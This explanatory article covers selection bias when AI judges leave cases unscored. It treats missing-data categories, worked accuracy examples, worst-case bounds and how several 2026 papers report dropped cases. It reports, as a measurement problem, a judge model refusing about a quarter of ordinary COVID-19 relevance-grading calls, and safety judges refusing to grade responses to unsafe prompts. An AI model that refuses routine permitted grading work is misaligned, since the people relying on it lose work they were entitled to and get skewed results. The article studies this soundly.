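# Selection bias from discarding cases an AI judge cannot score

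## How dropping unscored cases biases a result

An AI judge is a language model or reward model that scores, labels or compares the outputs of other models. Developers adopted AI judges because human grading is slow and costly, and because many chatbot requests, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, have no answer key that a simple program could check against. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, described three forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it is also given a correct solution, which is useful for mathematics. In July 2026, *Inside the Unfair Judge* described the AI judge as a standard evaluator in open-ended generation,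 alignment and preference learning.

Some cases never get a usable grade because the input is too long, the judge refuses, its reply contains no readable grade, or two judges contradict each other. Researchers often drop these cases and compute their results from the rest. If the dropped cases differ from the remaining ones, the result has an error that statisticians call selection bias. Much of the theory comes from survey researchers, who have dealt with the same problem for decades because some people never answer the questionnaire.

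### What the grades are for

One of an AI judge's two roles is evaluation. The judge grades each of a finished model's answers to a set of questions, and the average grade becomes the model's score.

In training, another model learns from the judge's output, usually in the form of preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores any response numerically and can then guide further training. They can also skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly towards the preferred responses, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) did both with labels from a single AI judge, and also tested a reward model as the labeller. The reward model beat the judge on a standard test of grading accuracy, but the models fine-tuned on its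 scores performed significantly worse, so high accuracy on such a test does not guarantee good training data.

### Where a case can vanish

Suppose one case is a question about disposing of an old pesticide, and the model under test and a rival each give a long answer. The researcher wants two judges to compare the answers, with each judge reading them in both orders.

The first reason a judge may fail to score a case is a length limit. A judge can take in only so many tokens (words or fragments of words), including the question, both answers and the grading instructions. If the total is too large, the software rejects the call or cuts the text. The judge's reply is limited too. In *JudgeSense*, a study of how judges react to reworded instructions, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave every judge the same limit of 1,024 output tokens. They reasoned that under a tight limit, a judge that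 opens with a preamble would be cut off mid-sentence and return a fragment instead of a verdict.

A refusal can also leave a case unscored. The word "pesticide" may be enough for the judge to decline, or for the company hosting it to block the call before the judge reads anything. If the judge does reply, its output may still be malformed, meaning that no allowed label or score can be read from it. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, part of the documentation for the AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, gives example code that searches the judge's text for a set pattern. If the program finds no match, it files the case as unscored, even if the text would look sensible to a person. A failed search doesn't distinguish refusals from malformed outputs, so Bellibatlu and colleagues logged them separately.

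System errors, such as a dropped connection, a crashed container or an empty account, have nothing to do with what the judge wrote. Two of the judges in *JudgeSense* stopped partway through one task because the prepaid balance ran out. Retrying helps, but Inspect's retry setting can rerun the whole case, including the tested model's answer, so the graded answer may not be the one produced before the error.

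Even when every call succeeds, a case can be dropped because the verdicts conflict. Judges tend to favour an answer for its position, often the first, so Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer in both orders. They treated inconsistent cases as ties, but other researchers discard them. Researchers face the same choice when two judges disagree.

Last, the judges may agree on a tie. Where the instructions allow ties, a tie is a valid verdict, and the case is dropped only because the analysis can't use it. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting position bias, works with two-way choices and so leaves ties out. The paper's qualitative conclusions held when each tie was counted as half a win instead, so dropping cases is not always harmful.

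UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* illustrates the effect on a score with four samples. One answer is correct, one is wrong, one hits a scoring error, and one gets a grader reply that the program cannot read. If the user has told Inspect to continue after errors (by default it stops), the reported accuracy is 0.5, or one out of two. The true accuracy for all four could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Inspect reports how many samples it scored and how many it failed to score, but these counts can miss grading failures. If the tested model answers a question twice and the grader produces one "correct" and one unreadable reply, the default averaging gives the sample full marks and counts it as scored.

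Complete-case analysis computes results only on cases that have every required verdict. This requirement excludes more cases when there are several judges, because one judge's failure removes the case for all of them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which used a panel of five, cautions that its complete-case results describe only the responses that every judge could score.

### Three kinds of missingness

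Whether the loss matters depends on why the verdicts are missing. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts before 1976 commonly assumed that values went missing totally at random. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the missing data. Three categories of missing data grew out of that work, and van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates them with a weighing scale.

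*Missing completely at random* means that every case has the same chance of being missing. For example, a scale's battery dies and some weights go unrecorded. For an AI judge, the equivalent is a network fault that makes calls fail regardless of their content. Running out of budget counts only if the cases ran in shuffled order. If the file was sorted by topic, the last topics are lost.

*Missing at random* is a weaker condition than its name suggests. It requires only that cases have the same chance of being missing within each group defined by the recorded data. For example, a scale that fails more often on soft surfaces meets the condition if the surface is recorded and weighings on the same type of surface are equally likely to fail. An AI judge that fails more often on long answers meets it if the researcher knows each answer's length and, among answers of equal length, the failures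 are unrelated to the verdicts.

*Missing not at random* means that whether a verdict is missing depends on what the verdict would have been, even after allowing for everything recorded about the case. An example outside AI is a scale that fails more often on heavy objects. The same problem arises when a judge labels responses as harmful or harmless, but its hosting company's filter blocks the most harmful text. The missing verdicts would mostly have been "harmful", and neither the length nor the topic of the responses explains why they are missing.

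In symbols, let *Y* be the verdict a case would get, *X* everything recorded about the case, and *M* = 1 if the verdict arrives. Then:

- completely at random: P(*M* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*M* = 1)
- at random: P(*M* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*M* = 1 | *X*)
- not at random: *Y* still matters after conditioning on *X*

*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's paper did not contain the phrase "missing completely at random"; it paired "missing at random" with a further condition, "observed at random". It also reports that later authors used "missing at random" in two senses, one concerning only the gaps that occurred and the other covering every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. The difference matters in practice for AI judges. A run in which every case happened to get a verdict trivially meets the first definition, but the same judge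 may still be prone to fail to give a verdict on bad answers, so anyone planning to use it again should care about the second.

The recorded data alone cannot refute the assumption that verdicts are missing at random, because the evidence against it would be the missing verdicts (Manski, *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, 2003). Surveys on volunteering show how the assumption can fail. People who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, so surveys overstate volunteering. This bias persists within demographic groups (National Research Council, *Nonresponse Bias*, 2013), so conventional adjustments cannot remove it.

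### The size of the bias

Coverage is the share of eligible cases that received a verdict. The true mean is a weighted average of the scored and the unscored cases, with coverage as the weight on the scored ones. Subtract that average from the mean of the scored cases, and one line of algebra gives

**mean of scored cases − true mean = (1 − coverage) × (mean of scored cases − mean of unscored cases)**

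Survey statisticians use the same expression for nonresponse bias. In *Nonresponse Bias Analyses at the National Center for Education Statistics*, Bose (2001) writes it as the nonresponse rate times the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. The expression also applies when an analyst discards ties and conflicting verdicts, with the share of cases kept replacing coverage.

Because the right-hand side is a product, the result is biased only if some cases go unscored and those cases differ from the scored ones. A judge can miss a third of its cases without biasing the average if those cases would have scored the same as the rest. Survey evidence supports this. The National Research Council cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias. It also describes two polls, one with a 25 percent response rate and a more rigorous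 one with 50 percent. Their results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points in the other seven.

Low coverage means that a result may be biased, but doesn't show that it is. High coverage limits the bias in an overall average. If each answer is either right or wrong and the judge fails to score 1% of them, dropping those answers can bias the average by at most one percentage point. This limit doesn't apply within subgroups, where coverage may be far lower.

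### A thousand answers

Suppose a model gives 800 short answers, of which 80% are correct, and 200 long answers, of which 40% are correct. Its true accuracy is 72%. The judge's verdicts are always correct, but it can score only 760 of the short answers and 100 of the long ones. Within each length, the answers it scores are correct at the same rate as those it can't score.

| | Answers | Correct | Scored | Correct among scored | Unscored | Correct among unscored |
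|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 640 | 760 | 608 | 40 | 32 |
| Long | 200 | 80 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 720 (72.0%) | 860 | 648 (75.3%) | 140 | 72 (51.4%) |

The reported accuracy is 648/860, or 75.3%. Coverage is 86%, and accuracy is 23.9 points lower on the unscored 14% of answers than on the scored ones, so the reported figure is too high by 0.14 × 23.9, or 3.3 points. The individual verdicts were all correct, but the judge scored only half of the long answers and nearly all of the short ones.

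A larger sample would not remove this bias. With 860 graded answers, the usual 95% confidence interval around 75.3% runs from about 72.5% to 78.2%, which already excludes the true value. With a million answers and the same pattern of failures, the interval would be much narrower but still centered near 75.3%.

The error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model writes only short answers, 74% of them correct, and the judge scores 95% of them, with accuracy the same among scored and unscored answers. The second model's reported accuracy is then 74%, which is right, but it ranks below a model whose true accuracy is two points lower.

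These verdicts are missing at random, since length accounts for the whole pattern, and reweighting by length would recover the 72%. The result changes if, of the same 200 long answers, the judge scores 60 of the 80 correct ones and 40 of the 120 wrong ones, perhaps because muddled reasoning produces both wrong answers and unreadable grades. The reported accuracy then rises to 77.7%, and reweighting by length lowers it only to 76%. An analyst would see that 60% of the scored long answers are correct, and could not tell from the recorded data that the figure for all long answers is 40%.

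Mistaken verdicts can also bias a score, even when the judge grades every case. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate this bias from how often the judge recognises a correct answer and how often it recognises a wrong one. If those rates are 90% and 70%, a judge that grades all 1,000 answers would pass 648 of the 720 correct ones and 84 of the 280 wrong ones, giving a score of 73.2% instead of the true 72%. Correcting for these mistakes doesn't account for cases the judge never graded, so a study may need both corrections.

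### Bounds that assume nothing about the gaps

Even if nobody knows why the verdicts are missing, it is possible to calculate the lowest and highest values the result could take, called worst-case bounds. Counting every unscored answer as wrong gives the lower bound, and counting every one as right gives the upper bound. In the original example, these are 648/1,000 and 788/1,000, so the true accuracy lies between 64.8% and 78.8%.

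Manski derives bounds on the average for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum. The lower bound is the average when every missing score is set to the minimum, and the upper bound is the average when every missing score is set to the maximum. For right-or-wrong grading, the distance between the bounds is 1 − coverage, which is 14 percentage points here. On a scale from 1 to 5, it is 4 × (1 − coverage). The bounds assume the existing verdicts are correct and don't account for sampling error, but they hold for all three kinds of missingness.

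These bounds are often too wide to support a conclusion. The second model's are 70.3% and 75.3%, both inside the first model's, so on this evidence alone either model could be better. The reported scores did rank the two models, but in the wrong order. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that inferences become less credible as their assumptions get stronger. Reporting only 75.3% for the first model assumes that its 140 ungraded answers are about as good as the 860 graded ones. Readers who see only the percentage can't tell that this strong assumption was made.

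### A wrong number or a missing lesson

In evaluation, dropping cases produces a wrong score. The error is usually fixable, because another AI judge or a person can grade the dropped answers later as long as someone kept them.

In training, dropping unscored cases changes what the model learns, because it learns nothing from a preference pair that has no label. If the failure rates for the thousand answers also apply to a thousand candidate pairs, long responses make up 20% of the pool but under 12% of what the model learns from. If the judge fails on every long pair, that share is zero. No incorrect figure appears to alert the developer, who must train the model again if the lost pairs are graded later.

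Whether the model then behaves worse on the missing kind of case has to be tested, since what it learned from short responses may carry over quite well. Training through a reward model is more concerning, because a reward model scores any response, including kinds absent from its training pairs. A gap that was visible in the labels is then hidden by scores that look confident. This concern is based on reasoning, and the size of the effect in practice has to be measured.

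Dropping ties also narrows the training data. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares labels from a rule-based method with labels from an AI judge, and drops every pair on which the judge's two verdicts tie. The authors acknowledge that even their main training population includes only pairs with a strict preference. A model trained on such data never sees a pair that the labeller rated equal, including pairs where both responses were equally bad.

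Safety data is especially exposed to this bias because the material a model most needs to learn to handle also trips filters. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used two AI judges to vet pairs that deliberately included adversarial content. The rules were to keep a pair when both judges approved it with adequate scores, to send it to a person when they disagreed, and to discard it when both rejected it or any score hit the minimum. The safety filter on one judge, Google's Gemini, blocked some of the adversarial examples. Those pairs missed the double check because only the other judge gave a verdict, and the authors logged them without counting them towards keep or discard.

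### A failed judge and a hard case

An easy case can go unscored and a hard one can be scored, because difficulty is how likely the tested model is to answer well, while judge failure means that the grading system returned no verdict. An easy question about household bleach may trip a filter, and if a judge loses mostly easy cases, the reported score comes out too low. A hard mathematics problem may have a one-line answer that any judge will grade, perhaps wrongly, and coverage statistics would not reveal the error. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, presented in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 attempts under the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution.

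In the same paper, GPT-4 and human experts agreed in 66% of 1,343 votes on first-turn questions when ties were included and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers counted as ties. Excluding both raised agreement to 85% of 859 votes, and the paper's well-known claim of over 80% agreement is based on this second kind of figure. Agreement on the 484 removed votes was therefore only about a third. Part of the increase is mechanical, since two judges choosing at random agree a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. But the removed votes were also plausibly the close calls, because among the remaining votes, agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two models being compared widened.

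Inspect handles a failure according to whose output was unusable. If the tested model ignores the required answer format, a scorer that extracts answers marks it wrong and keeps it in the average. If the grader's reply is unreadable, the case is unscored and drops out. This is fairer than counting the grader's failures as wrong answers, which in the thousand-answer example would report the lower bound, 64.8%, as the score. But the label "grader_failed" records only where the process broke. A rambling, half-finished answer can cause the grader to fail, so whether a verdict is missing can still depend on the quality of the answer.

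## How often unscored cases are dropped, and what papers disclose

The papers compared here, all from 2026, are a collection of examples. They give an idea of how large the losses can be and how much authors disclose, but estimating how often researchers drop unscored cases would require a random sample of papers. None of these examples is a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, so they don't show how often developers' own graders fail.

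### Outputs that a program could not read

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing AI judges in seven languages, gives the most detailed figures. It had twelve judges compare pairs of responses on five criteria, such as truthfulness and safety, and checked their verdicts against human preferences. On average, 90.5% of the expected verdicts were readable. The share was above 95% for eight of the judges, but ranged from 62.7% to 74.3% for the three lowest, all small open-weight models.

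Coverage depends partly on the program that reads the judge's output. Only 76.9% of the outputs followed the requested format exactly, so a program that required the exact format would have discarded the other 23%. The researchers' program also accepted variants such as "Response A" in place of "A", but it rejected contradictory verdicts, templates that the judge had not filled in, and any output longer than 10,000 characters.

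For some judges, the wording of the instructions mattered far more. In English, Qwen2.5-7B gave readable verdicts 99.4% of the time with the first of three versions, 31.3% with the second and 20.6% with the third. The rate for the larger Qwen2.5-72B rose from 43.3% to 85.3% to 100%. A coverage figure therefore describes a judge with a particular prompt, and another team using the same judge with a different prompt may get a very different figure. Rewording did not help in Yoruba, where between 23% and 26% of verdicts were unreadable with every version.

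Mikhailov and colleagues counted each unreadable verdict as an error. This suits a benchmark of judges, because returning a usable verdict is part of the task, but a higher score may then reflect better formatting rather than better judgement. When the researchers asked for an explanation before each verdict, with all five criteria in one call, the three judges with the lowest share of readable verdicts scored 7.0 points higher on average, while that share rose by 10.9 points. Six of the other nine judges scored lower.

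To check whether the rule affected their conclusions, the researchers recalculated accuracy using only readable verdicts. Across all twelve judges, the measured effects of asking for explanations and of separating the criteria changed by at most half a percentage point, and none changed direction. Other parts of the study used complete-case analysis. For example, the estimate of how strongly judges favour the first response includes only comparisons with a readable verdict in both orders. On average, 84.5% of comparisons met this condition. Phi-4-mini had the lowest share, at 54.6%.

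The researchers also chose their prompts using only the verdicts that the program could read. They picked one version of the instructions per language by a vote, in which each judge's results counted as a vote for the version with the best score on those verdicts. Unreadable verdicts did not lower a version's score. For English, the vote selected the second version, with which Qwen2.5-7B failed on more than two thirds of its verdicts.

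Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, excluded 1.51% of outputs because they were unreadable, or nearly 15,000 of about 978,000. They had asked 32 language models how much responsibility or blame a person in a story deserved, with four allowed answers from "no" to "high", and compared the answers with those of psychology experts. The excluded outputs were answers from the models under test rather than verdicts from an AI judge, but excluding them has the same statistical effect.

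The loss can be much larger for a single model. The table below shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on the responsibility questions with four prompts. The last column is calculated from the other two, with unreadable answers counted as wrong.

| Prompt | Readable answers | Reported accuracy | Accuracy with unreadable answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 100% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| Reason step by step | 87.8% | 39.9% | 35.0% |
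| Answer, then reconsider | 86.3% | 38.6% | 33.3% |
| Use a psychological theory | 91.9% | 38.1% | 35.0% |

All three longer prompts beat the direct one in the reported figures, but all three do worse than it if unreadable answers count as wrong. The reported accuracy describes the model when it gives a usable answer, while the last column describes what a user would get overall, so the right figure depends on which of these you want to know. There is a good case for counting unreadable answers as wrong, since the failure is the tested model's own. Step-by-step reasoning also beats direct answers in the paper's average across all 32 models and both kinds of question, by 43.1% to 40.5%, and that result is much safer because unreadable outputs were rare overall.

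Yu and colleagues also measured how well the models ranked the people within a story, and they dropped the whole story if even one answer was unreadable. If a model gives readable answers 85% of the time and its failures are independent, a story with three people is dropped 39% of the time. Yu and colleagues warn that high agreement with the experts does not show that a model reliably produces a usable answer. They publish the share of readable outputs for each model, task and prompt, which readers need for the recalculation above.

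Some cases are dropped before they reach the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two models answer multiple-choice questions and removed the final answer letter so that the judge could assess only the reasoning. A program had to be able to find the letter, so Fiedler collected five answers per question from each model, used the first one in the right format, and dropped questions for which neither model produced one. This removed 61 of 1,351 mathematics questions (4.5%), 6 of 969 engineering questions, and no biology or law questions.

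Dropping these questions probably did little harm to the comparison between the two models, because both had failed on them. Counting them as wrong would lower each model's accuracy in mathematics by about three percentage points and leave the gap of 0.3 points almost unchanged. Using the first well-formatted answer is also a kind of selection, but it is less visible because the number of questions stays the same. A model that takes five attempts to produce a readable answer can score as well as one that takes a single attempt. Fiedler's seven-point checklist for reporting evaluations that use AI judges includes the judge's error rates and confidence intervals, but not the number of excluded cases.

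An experiment can also cause scoring failures. *Inside the Unfair Judge* altered a judge's internal activity to make its scores more or less biased. Stronger interventions produced fewer valid outputs, so the paper allowed only those that kept at least 93% of outputs valid. Up to 7% of answers could still have no score after an intervention, so the average score afterward may cover a slightly different set of answers from the average before it.

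### Ties and contested pairs

Researchers also drop cases because the correct verdict is unclear, even though a judge could score them. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with PAJAMA, a system that judges using short programs written by a language model, on five sets of preference pairs. Before the test, they dropped ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, reasoning that accuracy on such pairs reflects annotation noise and not the quality of the judge.

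This argument is strong because a pair that splits four annotators two against two has no correct answer, and its label is close to random. A judge that has to pick a winner will then be right about half the time, however good it is. Suppose 700 of 1,000 pairs are clear and 300 are contested, and two judges are right on 90% and 80% of the clear ones. If both are right on half of the contested pairs, their overall scores are 78% and 71%. The contested pairs have narrowed the gap between the judges from ten points to seven and added noise. The filter is also fair between judges, because it depends only on the reference labels. A judge can't improve its score by failing on the hard pairs, as it can when researchers drop unreadable verdicts.

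Removing pairs that annotators disagree on limits the reported accuracy to clear pairs. A developer who uses the same judge to compare two similar models will have many close calls, with no annotators to remove them first. Disagreement can also reflect real differences in preference, since some annotators may value brevity and others detail. A judge that always sides with one group is biased, and removing these pairs hides that bias.

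Dropping ties also makes it impossible to test whether a judge can recognise one. Mikhailov and colleagues kept them, and found that judges declared ties far less often than people did. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five highest-scoring judges agreed with each other but not with the human annotator, and in 57% of those cases they picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. On safety in Yoruba, three judges matched the annotators only 6% of the time because they almost always picked a winner. Annotators called 94.6% of all 2,205 safety comparisons ties, so removing ties would have left about 120 comparisons and hidden this problem. Only one annotator labelled each pair, though a second person reviewed the work, so some of these ties may reflect personal opinion.

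Huang and colleagues used a different rule for their own system, in which each program abstains when its scores for the two responses are too close. If the programs together reached no decision, the researchers assigned a random label, so every test pair stayed in the results. On PandaLM, one of the five datasets, the programs decided 89.5% of the pairs and the system's accuracy was 70.4%. Leaving out the undecided pairs would have raised it to about 72.8%, assuming that half of the random labels were right. However, the researchers chose each program's abstention threshold by its accuracy on only the pairs that the program decided, which favors settings that make a program abstain where it would have been wrong.

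Researchers must also decide whether to keep or discard a pair when the verdict flips after the two responses swap places. Zheng and colleagues (2023) counted these pairs as ties, which kept them in the data. Discarding them would remove a large share of pairs with many judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, an average of 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap, ranging from 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

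Yu and colleagues give a fuller account of what their filter removed. Two psychology experts labelled 8,800 questions, and the researchers dropped the 1,161 on which the experts disagreed. They dropped 10.6% of the questions about scenarios they had constructed and 17.2% of those about stories adapted from Reddit posts. The mix of situations and of factors such as intention changed little, with no factor shifting by more than 2.4 percentage points. However, the remaining labels were more extreme. Among blame questions about the constructed scenarios, the share labelled "high" or "no" rose from 44.7% to 49.1%. Yu and colleagues add that comparing the questions before and after filtering cannot recover the disagreements themselves.

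Human annotators can also reject cases. Mikhailov and colleagues told theirs to reject a pair if either model had refused to respond, if checking the facts would take more than 15 minutes, or if they did not feel confident. The annotators rejected 245 of 2,450 pairs (10%), but the rate varied widely by language: 8 of 1,250 pairs in English, 26 of 200 in Norwegian, 97 of 200 in French, 114 of 200 in Spanish, and none in the other three languages. The benchmark's Spanish results therefore cover fewer than half of the original pairs, and none in which a model refused.

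### What the papers report about their losses

| Source | Cases affected | Share | Treatment and reason | Information about the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Verdicts from AI judges | 9.5% on average; 0% to 37.3% by judge | Counted as errors: no readable verdict | Rates by judge, language and prompt; accuracy recalculated on readable verdicts |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Pairs rejected by annotators | 10% | Excluded: refusals, or too hard to assess | Counts by language |
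| Yu and colleagues | Answers from tested models | 1.51% | Excluded: no readable answer | Rates by model, task and prompt |
| Yu and colleagues | Questions on which experts disagreed | 13.2% | Excluded: no agreed label | Make-up of the dataset before and after |
| Fiedler | Questions with no well-formatted answer | 1.6% | Excluded: no answer letter to remove | Counts by subject |
| Huang and colleagues | Ties and contested pairs | Dataset sizes listed after filtering | Excluded: annotation noise | The argument for excluding them |
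| Huang and colleagues | Pairs that PAJAMA left undecided | 3.4% on average | Given random labels to keep coverage complete | Rates by dataset |

In these examples, unreadable outputs removed between 1% and 10% of cases overall, and disagreement or rejection by people removed 10% or more in the papers that report a count. Losses for a particular judge or topic can be much higher than the overall rates. One judge lost 79% of cases with one prompt in English, and a judge in *JudgeSense* refused a quarter of its medical items.

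The table probably makes disclosure look better than it is, because a paper that drops cases without mentioning it could not appear there. Even the papers in the table mostly give just counts and rates. Two of the seven rows also include a comparison, one of results with and without the unreadable verdicts and the other of the dataset before and after filtering. Counts are enough to calculate worst-case bounds on the bias, but not its actual size.

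## A judge that refused a quarter of medical items

The judge that refused a quarter of its medical items in *JudgeSense* was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bellibatlu and colleagues designed the study to test whether a judge changes its verdict when someone rewords the request, not to study refusals. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each in two wordings. Their main measure is how often a judge's verdicts agree across the two wordings, minus how often they agree when the judge gets an identical prompt twice. The subtraction keeps ordinary randomness in a judge's output from looking like sensitivity to wording.

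The refusals occurred in a relevance task with 250 items. Each item has a search query and two passages from TREC-COVID, a collection of COVID-19 literature, and the judge picks the more relevant passage. Each judge was called four times per item, once for each combination of two wordings and two passage orders, for a total of 1,000 calls.

### Refusals counted as formatting errors

Sonnet's 1,000 calls ended as follows.

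| Outcome | Calls | Share of all calls | Share of completed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 583 | 58.3% | 77.6% |
| Malformed output | 168 | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| Refusal | 249 | 24.9% | |

A program that checks only whether it can read a verdict would count all 417 failed calls as formatting failures, a rate of 41.7%. The true malformed rate is 168 of the 751 responses that Sonnet completed, or 22.4%. That is still poor, but the larger figure would lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. Stricter formatting instructions might fix some of the 168 malformed outputs, but they would not help with the 249 refusals, which make up 60% of the failures.

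Switching judges would help more. On the same prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of calls, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other 22 judges refused none. So the refusals are due to one judge's safety behaviour at least as much as to the material.

Separating refusals from malformed outputs takes some care because providers label refusals differently. Anthropic's API returns "refusal", services that follow OpenAI's format return "content_filter", and Google returns "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". Code that checks for only one provider's labels would report no refusals from the others.

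Bellibatlu and colleagues also treat the two outcomes differently in the analysis. They count a malformed output as disagreement, because the judge finished its response but the program could not read it. When the judge refuses, they remove the pair from the sample, because there is no judgement to compare. They never round either outcome to the nearest label. They also don't treat refusal as its own label, since a judge that refused everything would then be perfectly consistent.

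The rule for refusals seems sound, but the rule for malformed outputs is more debatable because two unreadable responses may contain the same opinion. This matters a good deal for Sonnet, whose malformed rate was 32.7% under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other. Two of the five relevance templates didn't tell the judge to answer with only a single letter. Many of Sonnet's apparent changes of verdict are therefore changes in whether the program could read its answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude the same. They flag Sonnet's relevance result in their main table and leave it out of their claims about which tasks and judges are most sensitive to wording.

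### When rewording causes the refusal

Removing refused pairs can bias the results, because the researchers in this experiment vary the wording, and a new wording can itself make a judge refuse. Whether a pair stays in the sample is then partly a result of the experiment. Statisticians call this selection on a post-treatment variable. A drug trial has the same problem if it compares only the patients who finished the course, when the drug's side effects made some of them quit.

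Suppose a judge answers both wordings of 90 items out of 100 and changes its verdict on nine of them. On the other ten items, it answers the first wording and refuses the second. Among the answered pairs, rewording changed 10% of verdicts. If the judge would have changed its verdict on five of the ten refused items, the rate for all 100 is 14%. If going from an answer to a refusal also counts as a change, as it would for anyone relying on the judge, the rate is 19%. These last two rates measure different things, and neither can be calculated from the answered pairs alone.

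To make this visible, *JudgeSense* defines two further rates: how often a judge refuses exactly one of the two wordings, and how often it refuses both. The published totals allow a rough estimate of both rates for Sonnet. The 1,000 calls form 500 pairs, and 130 of these have no usable comparison. If those are the pairs with at least one refusal, Sonnet's 249 refusals mean that it refused both wordings in 119 pairs and just one in 11.

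On that reading, whether Sonnet answered depended on the wording (or chance) in about 2% of pairs. The objection to analysing only answered items is right in principle but applies to few of this judge's cases. More of the missing verdicts come from the 119 pairs where Sonnet gave none under either wording, apparently because of the content.

### What the two checks can settle

Dropping refusals also leaves the judges with different sets of items. If Sonnet skipped the awkward ones, comparing it with Haiku, which answered everything, would be unfair. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recalculated the results for the three Claude models on the 187 items that all three had answered in both wordings, a shared set that statisticians call the common support. The estimates moved by −0.008 for Haiku, −0.001 for Opus and +0.003 for Sonnet, so the difference in items does not explain the difference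 between the judges.

This check is weaker for Sonnet than it looks. Sonnet itself had refused most of the 63 excluded items, so removing them could change its estimate only a little. Haiku's result is more informative because Haiku did answer those items. Its estimate shifted by 0.008 with a quarter of the items removed. By the formula for the size of the bias, this means that Haiku's estimate on the removed items differed from its estimate on the rest by about 0.03. That is some evidence that the refused items are not extremely unusual, but it applies to Sonnet only if Sonnet would have responded to them much as Haiku did.

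For the other check, which makes no such assumption, Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds on how often Sonnet's verdicts agree across wordings. With 130 pairs missing, the published bounds are 0.486 and 0.746. That gap of 0.26 is wider than the largest average effect of rewording on any of the four tasks, which was 0.181.

The endpoints are less certain than the width. Sonnet's agreement rate in the main results is 0.584, or 216 of the 370 pairs without a refusal. That would put the bounds at 0.432 and 0.692, but the published lower bound implies 243 agreements. The difference of 27 may be pairs in which both outputs were malformed, if only one calculation counted them as agreeing. This is a guess that only the released call records could confirm. The width is 130/500, or 0.26, in either case.

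The common-support check is reassuring, since restricting the comparison to shared items does not change how the three judges compare. The bounds are on a different quantity, Sonnet's consistency across the whole collection, including the items it refused, and they span 26 percentage points. Someone choosing a judge for COVID-19 literature needs to know that second quantity. The common-support result should not make them more confident about it, because the shared items exclude everything that any of the three judges refused.

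Although the bounds are wide, they establish that Sonnet had the lowest raw agreement of all 25 judges on this task. Even if every missing pair had agreed, its rate would be only 0.746, and the lowest rate among the other 24 judges was 0.838. Opus refused too few calls for its own missing pairs to change this. The bounds cannot show how much of Sonnet's inconsistency comes from wording, which was already hard to tell because of the malformed outputs.

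Sonnet refused a quarter of the calls on the medical task and none on the other three, so its refusals clearly depend on the topic. Bellibatlu and colleagues go slightly further and describe the missing verdicts as not missing at random, but their data don't show whether refusals also depend on what the verdict would have been. For the simplest kind of verdict, the letter A or B, that seems unlikely, because every item appeared in both orders and the right answer was A exactly half the time. There is no reason for a judge to refuse a question about COVID-19 more often when the better passage comes first. The refused items could still be harder or more sensitive to wording, so although the share of missing verdicts was measured, its effect on the result is unknown.

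### Judges that refuse to grade harmful content

Safety evaluations lack this protection, because the property the judge must assess is often what triggers a refusal. *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages with English translations, has the clearest figures. *AfriGuard* tested three candidate AI judges for grading other models' responses to these prompts. Each blocked call was retried up to three times so that temporary technical errors would not inflate the counts.

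| Judge | Language of prompts | Safe prompts: judgements blocked or failed | Unsafe prompts: judgements blocked or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | English | 12 of 350 (3.4%) | 335 of 533 (62.9%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | African languages | 40 of 370 (10.8%) | 408 of 576 (70.8%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | English | 0 of 823 | 48 of 931 (5.2%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | African languages | 0 of 823 | 354 of 976 (36.3%) |
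| GPT-5.6 Sol | English | 0 of 823 | 1 of 928 (0.1%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | African languages | 0 of 823 | 1 of 928 (0.1%) |

Claude's totals are smaller because the researchers stopped its run early to save money. Unsafe prompts made up 60% of the English cases sent to Claude but only 37% of those it graded. A hypothetical model that responds properly to 95% of safe prompts and 60% of unsafe ones would score 74% on the full English set but 82% on the cases Claude graded.

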